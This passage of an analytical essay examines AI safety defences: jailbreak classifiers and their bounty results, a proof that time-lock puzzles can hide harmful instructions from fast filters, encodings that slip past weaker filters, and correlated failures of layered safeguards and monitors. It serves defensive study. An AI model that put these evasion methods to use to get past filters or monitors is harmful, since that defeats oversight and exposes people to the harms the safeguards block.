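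It is often hard to find a property of AI agents that rules out enough attacks. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that provable defences start from a security assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard or that attackers can't tamper with a certain part of the hardware. For AI agents, they write, "it is unclear what the security assumption could be". An agent's security often depends on a language model, which may respond differently to the same input each time. They compare the model to the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code, and ask what anyone could build on that feature if it worked only with some probability. A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets through 1%, which attackers can exploit.

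CaMeL partly answers them, because its assumptions can be written down. The user's request must be trustworthy, the privileged model must see no untrusted text, the interpreter must work correctly and the policies must suit the task. Christodorescu and colleagues themselves discuss CaMeL as a design that gives security checks something definite to examine, the plan's code, provided that the tools have clear meanings. Its assumptions can still fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter sometimes loses track of untrusted data that affect a value only by deciding which branch runs.

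These assumptions ensure only that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan. Users also want the agent to do what they meant, which nobody has defined precisely enough for an interpreter to enforce. Strictly separating instructions from data would not be enough, and would sometimes be wrong, because an agent that reads the manual for a new tool is supposed to follow the instructions in it. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that any data a model acts on must influence what it does, so poisoned data can mislead it without containing any instruction.

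The same group is more hopeful in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). The paper proposes provably separating instructions from data, verifiably limiting what each agent may do, and controlling where information can flow. The group expects these defences to eliminate "a large fraction of attacks" once researchers have solved the remaining problems. That seems plausible for attacks that make an agent send a file or spend money, because software can check such actions against a rule. It is less plausible when the harm lies in the meaning of a text, such as a chatbot's explanation of how to make a poison. No one has a rule that separates such explanations from a pharmacology lesson, so a defender has to judge each request or answer individually.

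## Whether defenders lack responses or the ability to recognise attacks

A defence can fail because it has no suitable response to an attack, or because it has one but doesn't recognise when to use it. The popular version of Ashby's law treats both failures as a lack of variety. A filter that judges each message to a chatbot, for example, usually has only two responses, letting the exchange continue or stopping it. Two are enough if the filter can tell which one to use, though by the strong form of the law they are far too few, since people can word a harmful request in endless ways.

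Suppose a chatbot receives 1,024 equally common kinds of request, half of them harmful, and a filter should refuse the harmful ones and let the model answer the rest. The requests have ten bits of variety, and the filter's two responses have one bit. But each response is right for 512 kinds of request, so the outcome "handled correctly" appears 512 times in each column of Ashby's table. With k, the number of repeats per column, equal to 512, the defender needs at least 1,024/512 = 2 responses. The filter has both, so it would make no mistakes if it recognised harm perfectly.

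Suppose the filter misjudges 1% of the kinds. It refuses about five harmless kinds and lets about five harmful ones through. A third response, such as answering with a warning, would not stop those five, because the filter classifies them as harmless and would still answer. An attacker who tried harmful kinds in random order would need about 86 attempts on average to find one of the five, and could then use it repeatedly. The result is no better if the filter errs at random, so that any harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through. Someone who sends the same request 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

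Sometimes a defence does have too few responses. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets may ask a chatbot what dose is dangerous, and a poisoner may ask the same thing. Refusing could harm the child, and a full answer could help the poisoner. Giving the number of a poisons helpline suits both cases, so adding that response helps even if the filter gets no better at telling the two people apart. To find out whether a failure came from too few responses or from poor recognition, a defender can check whether any available response would have worked. If one would have, adding more responses would not fix the problem.

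### What a controller gains by looking

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much recognition can help a controller. They compared open-loop controllers, such as a hand brake, which act without measuring the system, with closed-loop controllers, which measure the system first and choose their action accordingly.

Write X for the system's state before the action, X′ for its state afterwards and C for the action. The information the controller has gathered is the mutual information I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C), the amount by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the original state. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

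H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that any action can achieve blind. Each bit of information gathered can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their original proof relied on the conservation of entropy in closed systems. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper, they gave another, which treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Once the controller has chosen an action c, it is in the position of a blind controller that faces only those states for which it would choose c. The action can remove at most ΔH_open from the uncertainty about them. Averaging over all actions gives

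H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), and the theorem follows. Here ΔH_open must be the maximum over every possible distribution of starting states, as Touchette and Lloyd specify in the longer paper. This is because observing the state changes the distribution the controller faces, and an action that does little against the usual distribution may work very well against the few states that remain possible.

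One of their examples fits the filter exactly. The system is a single bit, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Neither action reduces uncertainty by itself, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller with a perfect sensor can always make the bit 0. If the sensor is wrong a fraction e of the time, the bit ends up as 1 with probability e, and the remaining entropy is

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

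For the filter, the original bit is whether the request is harmful, and the final bit is whether the filter handled it wrongly. If half the requests are harmful and the filter's error rate is 1%, the filter gains 0.92 bits of information about whether a request is harmful. This leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it handled the request wrongly, which is the minimum for any filter with that much information.

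Much of this was already in Ashby's entropy formula. The difference between his H(R) and H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, so with buffering the formula reads

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K.

This has the same form as Touchette and Lloyd's result, with K in place of ΔH_open. The two quantities are equal in a table where each pair of disturbance and response leads to one definite outcome, because a blind action can at most turn k equally likely disturbances into a single outcome. Touchette and Lloyd's result is more general because it also covers actions with uncertain effects and systems in which every available action increases the uncertainty. For example, if small differences at least double at each step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty growing.

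Their version also separates a lack of responses from a lack of ability to recognise attacks. I(X;C) can't exceed H(C), so a controller with two responses can use at most one bit of information, however much is available. But a thousand responses are no better than two if the controller has only enough information to choose between two. Defences that don't need to recognise an attack, such as a shell or a cipher, count entirely towards ΔH_open.

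The information also has to be about whether the request is harmful. A filter that refused every request with an even number of letters might carry a full bit of information about the request, but probably none about whether it was harmful. Entropy also doesn't distinguish between a wrongful refusal that wastes a student's afternoon and a missed request that helps someone make a weapon. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions. A defender could use one that weights the two mistakes differently.

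### Whether a filter must match the model

Some researchers doubt that a filter can gather enough information unless it is as capable as the model it guards. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this requirement "safety-capability parity". They studied jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Against each of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at least one of their jailbreaks worked on every one of 32 harmful requests.

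Wei and colleagues argued that jailbreaks work partly because a model's general training gives it more abilities than its safety training covers. GPT-4, for example, could follow requests in an encoding that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, so the encoding worked as a jailbreak only against GPT-4. A filter as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo would not have understood the requests it was passing on. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards as sophisticated as the model "may be necessary".

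Their argument concerns recognition, since a filter as capable as GPT-4 could still manage with two responses. Even recognition doesn't strictly require parity, because a filter can refuse whatever it can't read, which leads to more wrongful refusals rather than missed attacks. Refusing an obscure encoding would bother few people, but refusing every message in Welsh would shut out honest users who write in it. The policy also fails if the harmful text looks ordinary, because nothing then indicates that the filter has missed something.

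Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a source of attack prompts can make a model produce harmful output even though no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell those prompts from innocent ones. Such a model and source of attack prompts exist for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

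A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computing that extra machines can't speed up. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. For example, squaring 2 ten times, and keeping only the remainder on division by 33 after each squaring, gives 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can use a rule of arithmetic to get the same answer with two squarings. When the divisor is hundreds of digits long, only the person who made it from two primes knows the shortcut, so that person can lock a message in moments and everyone else has to do all the squarings to read it.

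In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle finds nothing unusual in the prompt.

The theorem shows only that some such model can exist. Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may behave in a contrived way, and they don't claim that any model on sale solves hidden puzzles. But they point out that cryptographers have seen contrived flaws become real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical edge case. That is a reason for caution about filters, but it doesn't make the flaw likely in any given model.

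The theorem also applies only to filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. Ball and colleagues defend the speed limit by arguing that anyone with a filter as powerful as the model could do without the untrusted model, and would then have to align the filter too. But a company could decide that a slow filter is worth the money. Ball and colleagues also prove theorems for filters with more time, though in two of these the model has to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

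Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters on a model's output, even ones that run for longer than the model. It defines an output as harmful if an oracle declares it so, and neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle. The harm is hidden in a puzzle that would take any practical filter too long to solve. This fits their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients better than it fits a recipe for poison, which a poisoner could use only after solving the puzzle. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to judge.

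All these results depend on cryptographic assumptions, which looked somewhat less safe by the end of 2026. The squaring puzzle is secure only if nobody can factor the large number or find another shortcut. A quantum computer could factor it efficiently, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains. Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from a problem called learning with errors, which they hope will resist quantum computers. The attack on HAWK does not by itself break either kind of puzzle. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December might affect one of them, but the companies have not named the algorithms. If an assumption did fail, the theorem would lose that support, and a filter might open the puzzles quickly, which would help defenders in this respect.

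Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) favour separation because it lets designers prove properties of one part at a time. They define success as meeting one condition for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and prove that designers can treat these as separate modules. The two results are compatible. The proof about modules is useful if someone can build a working harmlessness module, and Ball and colleagues show that for some models no fast filter without access to the model's internals can serve as one.

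### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues for a much broader limit, that any set of guardrails will miss some harmful prompts. Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system accepts. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts a later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

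His proof does not establish this. The truth that the guardrail can't prove has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Suppose a guardrail could prove this for some forbidden prompt x and a very large n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found that one, and output x. Writing n into the program takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n. This contradicts the statement, so the guardrail can't have proved it.

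The reasoning shows that a guardrail can't always prove how far a prompt can be compressed, but that has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful. Simple software can refuse, without error, every prompt of any length that contains the word "bomb", yet it can't prove which of those prompts no short program could generate. This policy is bad because it blocks historians and lets through anyone who avoids the word, not because of Gödel's theorem.

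There may well be questions about harm that no program can always answer correctly. Even then, a filter could refuse every prompt it could not confirm was harmless, so its only mistakes would be refusing harmless prompts.

Vassilev also considers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. His practical point is stronger here than his theorem, because nobody could write or test such a list. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible 100-word prompts. When NIST announced the proof, it recommended that organisations keep monitoring and updating their guardrails. This is sensible, but if the theorem really showed that every policy has a hole, every updated policy would have one too.

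### How learned filters have performed

Defenders can learn more from experiments than from these theorems about the filters they can buy or build today. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model turned the list into many example conversations. The researchers used these to train one classifier to judge the user's input and another to judge the answer as it was being written. Either classifier could stop the exchange.

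The researchers then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, one that works on the great majority of questions in a field. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

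This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use. A later version, trained to block questions about chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time against it, compared with 86% without the classifiers. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so we don't know how well the later, cheaper version would have resisted them.

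One report at first seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had recognised the harmful answers, but the response came too late because a fault let up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers by arranging an exchange so that the question or the answer looked innocent on its own. The researchers therefore switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It could still only let the exchange continue or stop it, but it had more information to decide with.

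The new classifier took 50% more computing power to run, so a smaller one was added in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity as the model writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. In the table comparing the four systems, a serious weakness is any attack that succeeded on more than five of eight questions.

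| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Running cost (earlier system = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

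The compute figures are relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the model they guard. The refusals include any justified ones, so the final system wrongly refuses at most one request in 2,000. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system without finding a universal jailbreak.

Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system, which is too little evidence to show that it is the most robust of the four. At the rate for the older system, which used separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older one. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the systems did not all guard the same model and the terms of the bounty changed.

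Bounty hunters may also not be the most capable attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the strongest current jailbreak against deployed classifiers evades them almost perfectly.

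Such elaborate attacks can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. But Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that the loss shrinks as models improve. It averaged 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6, and the strongest jailbreak caused almost no loss. A filter can therefore stop nearly all attackers and still give little protection against the best ones.

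### Variety, computation or information

These experiments do not support the claim that a defence must be as varied as the attacks on it. All four of Cunningham and colleagues' systems choose between the same two responses, and the researchers addressed the weakness they found by letting the classifier see more of the exchange. The jailbreaks that still work mostly do so because the system fails to recognise them, since stopping the exchange would have prevented the harm.

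The case for parity of computation is stronger but incomplete. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of wrongful refusals, as Wei and colleagues would have expected. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, however, the linear probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, with a tiny fraction of the computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues put the computation for a probe at about 377,000 calculations per token, against eight billion for a small separate language model. The probe needs so little because the guarded model has already interpreted the text. This is consistent with Ball and colleagues' theorem, which covers only filters without access to the model's internals.

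More computing can't extract information that a message doesn't contain. A toxicologist and a poisoner may send a chatbot the same message. If one in a hundred senders is a poisoner, even the largest model can't tell which one from the message alone. A simple check of a hospital login, however, might identify many of the honest senders.

The evidence therefore best supports the view that a defender needs enough information to choose the right response, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the variety of the attacks. One bit per request may be enough, even when requests vary in thousands of ways. But the filter must have that bit for the requests attackers actually send. The filter with a 1% error rate gathers an average of 0.92 bits per request, but none of that information helps against an attacker who sends only the five kinds of request it misses.

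## Whether different defences fail on different attacks

If a filter misses five kinds of harmful request, a second defence that catches those five would close the gap. If variety is what matters, adding a different kind of defence should always help. How much it helps depends on correlated failure, the tendency of separate defences to fail on the same attacks.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack has to get past both. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks succeed. If they share all their blind spots, 10% succeed, and the second filter adds nothing but its cost. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For miss rates p₁ and p₂,

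joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always miss the same attacks. For two 10% filters the formula becomes 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.36 lets 4.2% of attacks through. An attacker who tries attacks at random then needs about 24 attempts on average, compared with 100 against independent filters and ten against identical ones.

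A count of variety shows little about whether two defences fail on different attacks. Two filters that can each pass or stop a message have four combinations of verdicts, or two bits, whichever attacks they miss. Entropy is a better measure, because an exact copy of a filter adds none. But a second filter that differs from the first only on harmless messages adds entropy without stopping any more attacks. A second defence helps only in the rows of Ashby's table where the first one fails.

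### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to use variety in much the same way to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works well only if separate programmers make mistakes that show up on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

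Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different 200 for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

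The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If versions with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them, although independent failures would have overlapped on less than one input on average.

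Some of the overlap came from shared mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Other shared mistakes caused few joint failures. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this goes wrong only in borderline cases and made versions fail together just eight times.

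Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, explain that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. Programs that look different inside can therefore fail on the same inputs, and there is no obvious reason why filters should do better.

They wrote the reply nearly five years after their first paper because supporters of the method had criticised the experiment. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. The critics pointed to their own experiment with six versions in six programming languages, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

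Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults doesn't show how often versions fail together, a figure the UCLA papers did not report. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, so it left programmers less room to differ than their own short specification did. A NASA-led experiment used a method close to UCLA's to develop 20 versions at four universities, and it also found that the versions did not fail independently.

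Knight and Leveson seem to have been right that program versions don't fail independently, but voting still helped. In their data, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. In the NASA experiment, the improvement was thirtyfold, from 0.6% to 0.02%. If failures had been independent, Knight and Leveson's groups of three would have failed about 600 times less often than single versions, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated how safe the system was.

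Wrongly assuming that defences fail independently matters most where people need extreme reliability. US aviation regulators in effect require critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that testing can neither establish reliability at this level nor justify the assumption of independence. A company that stacks three filters, each with a miss rate of 0.1%, might advertise a combined miss rate of one in a billion. That figure assumes the filters fail independently, and checking it directly would take billions of realistic attacks.

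### Combined defences for image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one. They attacked three combinations, with full knowledge of each defence, and defeated all three.

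One defence combined two methods that seemed usefully different. It reduced the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothed the image, which removes large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, attackers had to alter the images only 23% more to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, beating the combination took smaller alterations than beating colour reduction alone.

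Another combined defence used three detectors that different researchers had designed separately. The table shows what share of the attacks built to fool one detector also fooled each of the others.

| Detector the attack was built to fool | Also fooled a classifier that reads the image | Also fooled a classifier that reads inner layers | Also fooled a check for unusual final-layer activity |
|---|---|---|---|
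| Classifier that reads the image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Classifier that reads inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Check for unusual final-layer activity | 21% | 18% | 100% |

How much a second defence helps depends on which defence the attacker can already fool. Adding the final-layer check stops only 8% of the attacks that fool the inner-layer classifier, while adding the inner-layer classifier stops 82% of those that fool the final-layer check. But an attacker can also target the whole combination. He and colleagues did this by treating three detectors as a single detector whose output was the strongest alarm among them. Their attacks needed alterations 60% larger than those needed against an undefended classifier, but still too small for a person to notice.

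A designer can also train one model to resist several kinds of attack, instead of combining defences. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that this usually lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The attacks they considered included some that change every pixel a little and some that make larger changes to a few pixels. On the photographs, a model trained only against the first kind classified 71.0% of images correctly under that kind of attack, and a model trained only against the second kind classified 66.2% correctly under the second. If the attacker can choose between the two, a single model could therefore be expected to reach 66.2% at best. The best one that Tramèr and Boneh trained reached 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the model trained only against small changes to every pixel.

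Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some conflict between defending against different attacks is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. Each input has one strong clue to the right answer and a great many weak ones. Small changes everywhere can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier facing this attack should rely on the strong clue. A single large change can reverse the strong clue but barely affects the sum of the weak ones, so a classifier facing this attack should rely on the weak clues. No classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks. In Ashby's terms, the responses that succeed against one attack fail against the other, and the defender has to choose a response before seeing which attack it is. Real images might work like this too, but Tramèr and Boneh did not show that they do.

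Attackers can also mix different kinds of attack. A photograph classifier trained against both pixel noise and rotation was right 65.7% of the time when attackers had to choose one, but 56.0% of the time when they could use some of each. Training against each known attack would not have covered the mixtures.

Later work has qualified these results without overturning them. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are too few, but that the defences in a larger, more diverse set can complement one another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and finds that the conflict is often one-way. Training against pixel changes improved resistance to most "semantic" attacks, which alter an image in more recognisable ways, but training against most semantic attacks tended to weaken resistance to pixel changes.

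*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives one network several specialised parts and a router that picks a part for each image. On a set of images with 100 categories, the best system correctly classified 73.58% of unaltered images and 39.65% under all three kinds of attack, the latter about two percentage points more than the best earlier method tested. Admitting more specialised parts raised accuracy under each ordinary kind of attack. But the extra variety also gave an attacker a choice of weak points, and steering images to the wrong part could cut accuracy to 15.67%, compared with 38.18% when the parts were more alike.

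### What language models get wrong together

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program and to have one model check another. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with N-version programming again. In both cases, the gain depends on how similar the models' errors are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among the 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so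 did accurate models from different companies, so this similarity may grow as models improve.

These percentages do not translate directly into miss rates for filters. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A filter can be wrong about an attack only by passing it, so a defender needs to know how often two filters pass the same attack. The results do apply to models that grade other models. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

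Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same problem. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. Chen had predicted only 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and any problem with a faulty answer key would also count as a shared failure. Still, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17.

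Correlations between pairs of defences don't determine how often three or more fail together. For example, three filters might face four equally common attacks. All three miss attack A, and each also misses one other attack that the other two catch. Each filter misses half the attacks and each pair misses a quarter, so a security team that tested them only in pairs would see the miss rates expected of independent filters. But all three together also miss a quarter, twice the eighth that independence would give.

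Choosing models from different developers may help less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on true and false claims, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell.

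The formula for two filters helps to explain this. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each filter's own miss rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers the joint rate to 2.0%. A defender who picks a less accurate filter to get a different supplier may well miss more attacks. However, Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims rather than attacks, and an attacker who looks for shared errors could make those errors matter more.

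In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, argue that AI agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products share, have a common risk that no amount of redundancy removes. They also find that adding monitors built on the same model cannot reduce the share of missed attacks below a certain floor. For example, suppose 2% of attacks exploit a flaw in the shared model and get past every monitor built on it, while each monitor independently misses 10% of the rest. Two monitors together then miss 3.0% of all attacks, and five or even a hundred miss 2.0%. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are also illustrative, so their work shows that there would be a floor but not how high it is in any real system. A monitor built on a different model would lower the floor only if that model did not have the same flaw.

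### Safeguards in a stack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards worked in quite different ways. For example, one was a separate model trained to judge requests and answers, while another altered the characters of a prompt several times and took a vote on the results. The attackers knew which safeguard they faced.

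Without any safeguard, one attack succeeded 74% of the time. The trained judge alone reduced this to 3% and the voting system alone to 65%, while the other five safeguards made no clear difference. Counting safeguards would therefore have greatly overstated the protection. The judge's results also varied by attack, and one in which a model rewrote its own prompts got past it 19% of the time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also asked why safeguards fail together. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two safeguards fail on similar requests even if they share no flaw. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. The overlap may therefore come more from the requests than from the safeguards, much as difficult inputs exposed unrelated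 faults in Knight and Leveson's programs. If so, using more diverse safeguards would not remove the overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the safeguards' separate refusal rates that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Few people would use a chatbot that refused so many harmless requests, even if it was safe.

These seven safeguards are not a fair sample of what defenders can combine. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) points out that a similar seven-layer stack contained only one language-model judge and no layer of handwritten rules. Rules may fail on quite different attacks than a judge does. Wording that fools a language model won't get past a rule that lets an email agent write only to addresses inside the company. But that rule won't stop the agent from sending bad advice to a colleague, which a language model might notice.

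There is some evidence for combining defences with different jobs. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tests defences against a widely used list of ten risks for language-model applications. A refusal filter alone stopped the jailbreaks and the attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions. Limits on use stopped attacks that ran up unlimited costs. They also prevented a leak of sensitive information, because that attack needed several steps and hit the limit before it finished. Only the full set of defences stopped the attacks meant to make the system take actions it shouldn't. These results support adding responses, as Ashby's law implies, because each defence stopped some attacks that another did not.

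### One flaw under most of the web

When many organisations run the same software, their defences can all fail at once. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

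A flaw in one codebase had exposed a large share of the web, but a single fix gave every site owner a remedy to install. If ten languages had each run 7% of websites, a flaw in one would have exposed a tenth as many sites. But the researchers would have had ten codebases to audit, and the less popular ones might have gone unexamined for years. Shared software is therefore better than varied software when defenders find a flaw first and install the fix quickly, and worse when attackers find it first.

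TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word of the flaws leaked early in this case, and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. That is mildly encouraging for shared software, but it is only one episode, and the result might have been very different if attackers had found the flaws months earlier.

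Different defences help when an attacker has to beat all of them, but with a mixture of software, beating any one is often enough. A website would not have become safer by running half its pages in PHP and half in another language, because a flaw in either could have let an attacker in. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others instead limited access to their sites for a time. That defence did not depend on PHP being sound, so it could work even if the flaws were worse than anyone knew, but it also kept out some intended users.

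## Whether varying a defence helps when the attacker adapts

In Ashby's game, the defender sees the attack before choosing a response. In practice, defenders usually have to choose first. A company sets up its filters and networks, and attackers can then study them for months before choosing an attack.

Suppose a defender has ten settings, each of which stops all but one of the ten known attacks, and each misses a different one. A defender who sees the attack first can always win by choosing any of the nine settings that stop it. But if the attacker sees the setting first, the attacker always wins by using the one attack it misses. The other nine settings then don't help, because extra responses help a regulator only if it can fit its response to the disturbance. A defender whose setting is visible before the attack must therefore rely on buffering, and is safe only if a single setting stops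 every attack.

Hiding the setting recovers some of the loss. If the defender picks a setting at random and the attacker can't find out which, an attack works one time in ten. So how much a varied defence helps depends on what attackers can learn about it and how long that knowledge stays true.

### Why averages mislead

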